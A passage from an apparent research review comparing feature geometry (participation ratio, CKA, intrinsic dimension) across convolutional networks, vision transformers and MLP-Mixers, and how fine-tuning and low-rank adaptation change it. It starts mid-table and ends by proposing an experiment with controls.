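| Halo attention (overlapping windows) | 84.0 | 83.8 |
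| Shifted-window attention | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Global attention to a coarsened grid | 83.2 | 78.6 |
| 7 by 7 depthwise convolution | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Deformable convolution | 84.1 | 83.8 |

Global attention lost 4.6 points and convolution lost nothing, so the choice of block affects some families more than others. *UniNeXt* (2023) also finds that putting the mixing layers in a common body narrows the gaps between them and changes their ranking. Swapping layers in only one body would therefore measure both what each layer does and how well it suits that body.

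Hu and colleagues measured receptive fields and how stable the predictions were when the images were shifted, rotated or rescaled. They did not measure rank or isotropy, and they left out the token-mixing MLP. They also trained the convolutional versions with batches four times as large as those for the attention versions.

Using CKA, Yu and Park found that the early stages of VMamba and MambaOut were similar, while VMamba's final blocks differed both from MambaOut and from VMamba's own earlier blocks. They also scaled single tokens from the last block to length 1 and passed them to the network's own classifier. The average accuracy was 52.5 per cent for VMamba and 31.5 per cent for MambaOut, so VMamba stores more of the class information in the direction of its vectors and MambaOut more in their length. The two networks differ in their blocks as well as their mixing layers, and Yu and Park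 acknowledge that they cannot isolate the state-space layer's contribution.

No study that combines the swap with measurements of dimension and drift at each layer has come to light. It would need at least five versions of one network, with global attention, window attention, a token-mixing MLP, a depthwise convolution and no mixing at all, and each explanation predicts a different grouping:

| If the geometry comes from | the versions should group like this |
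|---|---|
| attention itself | both attention versions together, apart from the MLP and the convolution |
| global reach | global attention with the token-mixing MLP, window attention with the convolution |
| the body | all five together, including the one without mixing |

Running all five in both of the blocks that Hu and colleagues used would show whether the grouping holds when the parts around the mixing layer change. Researchers could also switch off one mixing layer at a time inside each trained network and measure how the features change. *SlimFormer++* (2026) does something similar for three-dimensional medical images. To decide where a network needs mixing layers, it compares the features before and after each one, and again with that layer bypassed. The same test would show which mixing layers change the effective rank.

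## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Fine-tuning trains a network on a new task, starting from the weights it learned on an earlier one. Researchers usually replace the final classifier, because the new task has its own categories, and then train the whole network with small steps. This offers a way to test whether the architecture or the task sets the shape of the features. If the architecture does, a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Mixer should remain different after learning the same new task, whereas their features should become more alike if the task does.

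Fine-tuning is short, so a difference between architectures that survives it may be left over from pre-training. A difference can also vanish because neural collapse pulls the last layer of every classifier towards the same arrangement. Earlier layers are therefore more informative than the last one, and it also helps to compare the fine-tuned networks with networks that learned the new task from random weights.

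### Early layers change least

Raghu and colleagues took vision transformers pre-trained on JFT-300M, fine-tuned them on several datasets, and used CKA to compare each block's features before and after. The features changed little on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the pre-training images, and more on retinal scans and satellite images. The first four or five layers kept nearly the same features on every dataset and at every model size, so Raghu and colleagues think these layers are not specific to any task. A transformer trained on 3 per cent of JFT-300M also had lower layers very similar to those of one trained on all of it, but the higher layers needed much more data to match.

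*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports the same trend for ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. The exception was the output of the second matrix in the sixth block's MLP, which changed sharply although the first matrix's output did not. Jiang and colleagues had traced the long background vectors in an open CLIP model of the same size to the MLP of layer 6. Fine-tuning may have changed how the MLP produces these vectors, which would lower the CKA score at that point, but this is only a guess. Comparing the lengths of the patch vectors before and after fine-tuning would test it.

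A ResNet may keep its early features as well. In the master's thesis *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) compared three versions each of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer: one with random weights, one pre-trained on ImageNet, and the pre-trained one after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. The method, persistent homology, grows a ball around every point in a cloud and records the ball sizes at which separate pieces of the cloud merge and at which loops and hollow spaces appear and fill in. Świder made one record per category and measured the distances between the records of the three versions.

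In the first stage of ResNet-50, the records of the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions formed one group, separate from those of the random network. The pre-trained and fine-tuned records began to separate in the second stage and were mostly distinct by the last. In the vision transformer, they began to separate around block 5 and were largely distinct by block 7. Fine-tuning therefore preserved the early geometry of both networks and changed the rest, as Raghu and colleagues found for transformers alone.

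These records do not show how many directions the features fill. Ten points spaced one unit apart along a line have the same record as ten points that are all one unit from one another. In both cases nine pieces merge at the same moment and no loops form, but the participation ratio is 1 for the line and 9 for the equidistant points. Świder also judged the groups by eye on two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances.

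Early layers could also stay the same simply because they receive smaller updates. Billa (2026) tested this on language models in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. In all but one of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, features changed more in layers closer to the output. Billa then rescaled every layer's update after each step so that all layers changed by the same proportion of their weights, 0.1 per cent.

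The effect of this control depended on the design of the block. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 apply attention first and then the MLP, and their later layers still changed more in 10 of 12 cases. Pythia and CodeGen apply both to the same input and add the results, and their later layers still changed more in only 2 of 8 cases. The contrast was smaller in larger models. Vision transformers and Mixers use the first design, so their later layers might also still change more under this control, but the image studies did not apply it. Without that test, the stability of the early layers is weak evidence that their features suit every task.

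### Participation ratio before and after fine-tuning

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, measured dimension directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart, and computed the participation ratio at several layers before and after. To find out how many of the old directions survived, they also computed the effective number of shared dimensions,

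$$\mathrm{ENSD} = \mathrm{CKA} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{before}} \, \mathrm{PR}_{\text{after}}}.$$

Suppose a cloud of features spreads evenly over ten directions, and fine-tuning keeps five of them unchanged and removes the rest. The participation ratio falls from 10 to 5, and the CKA between the old and new features is 0.71. Multiplying the CKA by the square root of the product of the two participation ratios, which is 7.1, gives 5 shared dimensions. A network that only selects from its old features should therefore end with a lower participation ratio, nearly equal to the number of shared dimensions.

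Fine-tuning the ResNet-18 without rescaling its weights did not lower its participation ratio. The expected pattern appeared only when Lippl and Lindsey first multiplied the pre-trained weights by a factor below 1, which also raised accuracy. A small seven-layer vision transformer seemed to show the pattern without rescaling. Scaling its weights up gave it more directions before and after fine-tuning, while scaling them down gave it fewer and sharply reduced the number it shared with its pre-trained version. Rescaling in either direction lowered its accuracy.

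This difference between the ResNet and the transformer on the same task could come from the optimiser rather than from convolution and attention. Lippl and Lindsey trained the ResNet with gradient descent and the transformer with Adam, and Ruan and colleagues found that these two optimisers give different effective ranks even in the same network.

Lippl and Lindsey explain the effect of rescaling with a toy model, a linear network in which each input feature $d$ has its own weights. If the output weights restart near zero, fine-tuning finds the solution that fits the new data with the lowest value of

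$$\sum_d |a_d| \; q\!\left(\frac{2\beta_d}{|a_d|}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z \,\mathrm{arcsinh}(z/2),$$

where $a_d$ is the weight of the feature after pre-training and $\beta_d$ its weight after fine-tuning. Suppose the new task needs a total weight of 1, and two features could supply it equally well. If $a_d = 1$ for both, splitting the weight between them lowers the sum by 48 per cent, so the network has a strong reason to use both. Multiplying the hidden weights by 0.1 reduces $a_d$ to 0.01, and splitting then saves only 16 per cent. Smaller pre-trained weights thus weaken the preference for spreading the work over many features.

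Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended this model and repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with fifty random choices of the two categories. They varied the scale of the weights in the first layer and first three stages before pre-training, in the whole network before pre-training, or in the final classifier before fine-tuning. In each case, smaller weights made the last layer lose dimensions during fine-tuning and keep mostly old ones, and generally improved accuracy. Smaller weights in the early layers also raised accuracy with Adam, with a split of 60 and 40 categories, and when the new task was to tell apart two digits from SVHN, the house-number dataset. They measured dimensions only on the CIFAR-100 task.

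The toy model may not explain the behaviour of these ResNets. Batch normalisation removes the scale of the convolution weights before it, so halving those weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Halving them also doubles their gradient, which makes each update four times as large relative to the weights. Small weights may therefore act partly as a higher learning rate. Anguita and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out batch normalisation and skip connections. Whatever the mechanism, the scale of the weights determined whether the same architecture compressed its last layer on the same task, so a single fine-tuned ResNet can't represent convolutional networks in general.

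### Fine-tuning can shrink differences from pre-training

Fine-tuning on a shared task can make networks more alike. *Objectives Matter* (2023) compares ViT-Base vision transformers after pre-training without labels and again after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a masked autoencoder (MAE) became very similar by CKA to a network trained with DINO, and the two remained similar when the DINO network was fine-tuned too. In a comparison of MAE with MoCo v3, which learns by matching views of an image, the attention layers and the normalisation layers after them became much more alike. The first matrices of the MLPs became more alike in the early and middle layers but less alike in the late ones.

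Feng, Xu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, DINO needs almost five times as many principal components as MAE to hold 90 per cent of its variance. A high CKA between the two networks after fine-tuning suggests that this gap narrowed, because the score cannot exceed the cosine between their sorted lists of variances along the principal components. The many low-variance directions could still differ. The result supports the view that training determines the geometry, but since both networks use self-attention, it cannot show whether a ResNet and a transformer would converge in the same way.

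### Separate clouds for each category

Fine-tuned features can also differ in how each category is arranged. In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel fitted a separate probability model to each category's features at each stage of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Each model is a mixture of Gaussians, with the number of Gaussians determined by the data. Its log-density is high where the category's images crowd together. To keep the fit manageable, they first reduced the features to 16 principal components in the first two stages and 64 in the last two.

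In the last two stages, the categories fell into two groups. In one, the images' log-density was much higher on average and varied about ten times less. Yet the images within each of these categories were no closer together on average, so Jamroż and Kurdziel infer that each category consists of several tight, well-separated clusters. The networks also memorised images from these categories more often than images of intermediate density in the other group, and the categories were easier to disturb with small changes to the input. A convolutional network without skip connections had no such groups, but it had only eight layers, so either its depth or the missing skip connections could explain the difference.

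A flat cloud would produce much the same signature as several tight clusters. Suppose a category fills 64 directions evenly, and then the directions become correlated in pairs at 0.999. The average squared distance between images does not change, but the average log-density rises by about 99, and the participation ratio falls from 64 to about 32. Jamroż and Kurdziel's measure of complexity would also rise, because it compares each category with a Gaussian that has no correlations. They did find more clusters in the high-density categories, but they describe those counts as fragile. Measuring each category's participation ratio would help to distinguish flattening from clustering.

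ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 were used to test whether the groups seen in the ResNets also form in other networks with skip connections. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Neither network had groups in its early blocks. Some deeper blocks had two groups, as in the ResNets, while in others the log-density varied little for any category. The two networks behaved alike in this respect, which fits the idea that the parts they share matter more than the choice between attention and a token-mixing MLP.

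Of these studies, only this one includes all three families, but they were not all trained or measured the same way. Jamroż and Kurdziel trained the ResNets directly on the target images, without ImageNet pre-training or sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers feature rank. They used the class token for the transformer and an average over positions for the other two. The comparison between the transformer and the Mixer is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison with the ResNets.

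Scheidt and Hansen (2023), in *Universality of Intrinsic Dimension of Latent Representations Across Models*, also worked category by category, using three image transformers and the categories of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Intrinsic dimension differed between categories but was similar across the three networks, regardless of pre-training method or model size, and remained so after fine-tuning. If the estimates are sound, they suggest that the data are the main influence on intrinsic dimension. However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports a negative result on such estimates and examines which factors may drive them. CIFAR-100 also has only 600 images per category, and small samples pull high estimates down, which could make the networks look more alike than they are. All three networks are transformers, so the result does not show whether the type of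 mixing layer affects intrinsic dimension.

### Low-rank adaptation

Many researchers now fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weights and adds a small trainable change to selected matrices. The change is a product of two thin matrices, so its rank $r$ is low, often between 1 and 64. LoRA works with convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers, so it would be a convenient common protocol.

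The available comparisons report only performance, not feature geometry. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) applied LoRA to six models, including ConvNeXt, two vision transformers and the state-space network VMamba, but did not test a Mixer. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of the six, and its rank had little effect. Between ranks 1 and 16, accuracy ranged from 76.1 to 76.5 per cent for ConvNeXt and from 75.9 to 77.0 per cent for ViT.

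*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no gain from LoRA ranks above 4 in a small and a large transformer. In the large one, LoRA at rank 4 trains 786,000 weights, or 0.26 per cent of the network. With three random seeds per setting, the paper could not distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning, whose results varied about twice as much between seeds.

A low-rank change to a layer's weights can still alter the geometry of its features. Suppose a feature cloud has variance 1 in each of 100 directions, so its participation ratio is 100. A rank-1 change can raise the variance in one direction to 50, which lowers the participation ratio to about 8.5 while the exact rank stays at 100. A rank-1 change can also add a vector that most images share, which is drift. Models fine-tuned at ranks 1 and 16 may therefore have different feature clouds even if their accuracy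 is equal.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, measures drift and dimension in a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a Mixer before and after the same fine-tuning:

| Study | Convolutional networks | Image transformers | Mixers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | no | fine-tuned | no | CKA |
| Świder | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | no | persistent homology |
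| Lippl and Lindsey | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | no | participation ratio |
| Anguita and colleagues | fine-tuned | no | no | participation ratio |
| Jamroż and Kurdziel | trained from scratch | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | density of each category |
| Scheidt and Hansen | no | fine-tuned | no | intrinsic dimension |

The ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 that Jamroż and Kurdziel used are public and had similar pre-training, so a comparison of the three architectures mainly needs a ResNet with the same ImageNet training. Researchers would fine-tune all three models with one optimiser, then repeat the experiment with a second. They would measure features on the same held-out images from the new task before and after fine-tuning. If they used ImageNet images before and CIFAR-100 images after, the measured change would include the effect of switching images as well as fine-tuning.

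The outcome could be a single number for each pair of families $A$ and $B$ at each depth,

$$g = \frac{\left|\ln \mathrm{PR}_A^{\text{after}} - \ln \mathrm{PR}_B^{\text{after}}\right|}{\left|\ln \mathrm{PR}_A^{\text{before}} - \ln \mathrm{PR}_B^{\text{before}}\right|}.$$

A value of $g$ near 1 means that the difference between the families remains after fine-tuning, and a value near 0 means that the new task removed it. Because $g$ uses logarithms, it compares the ratios between direction counts. If two networks go from 200 and 100 directions to 50 and 25, the difference in counts shrinks from 100 to 25, but $g$ is 1 because one network still uses twice as many directions as the other. The measure is useful only where the families differ clearly before fine-tuning.

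One control is to train each family on the new task from random weights as well. If the pre-trained networks keep a difference that the newly trained ones lack, pre-training explains it better than architecture does. A second control, Billa's equal-sized updates, would show whether the early layers stay the same because their features suit the new task or because training hardly moves them. Running the experiment on tasks with ten and a hundred categories would also help to expose neural collapse, which should pull the last layers of all three families towards 9 and 99 directions respectively.
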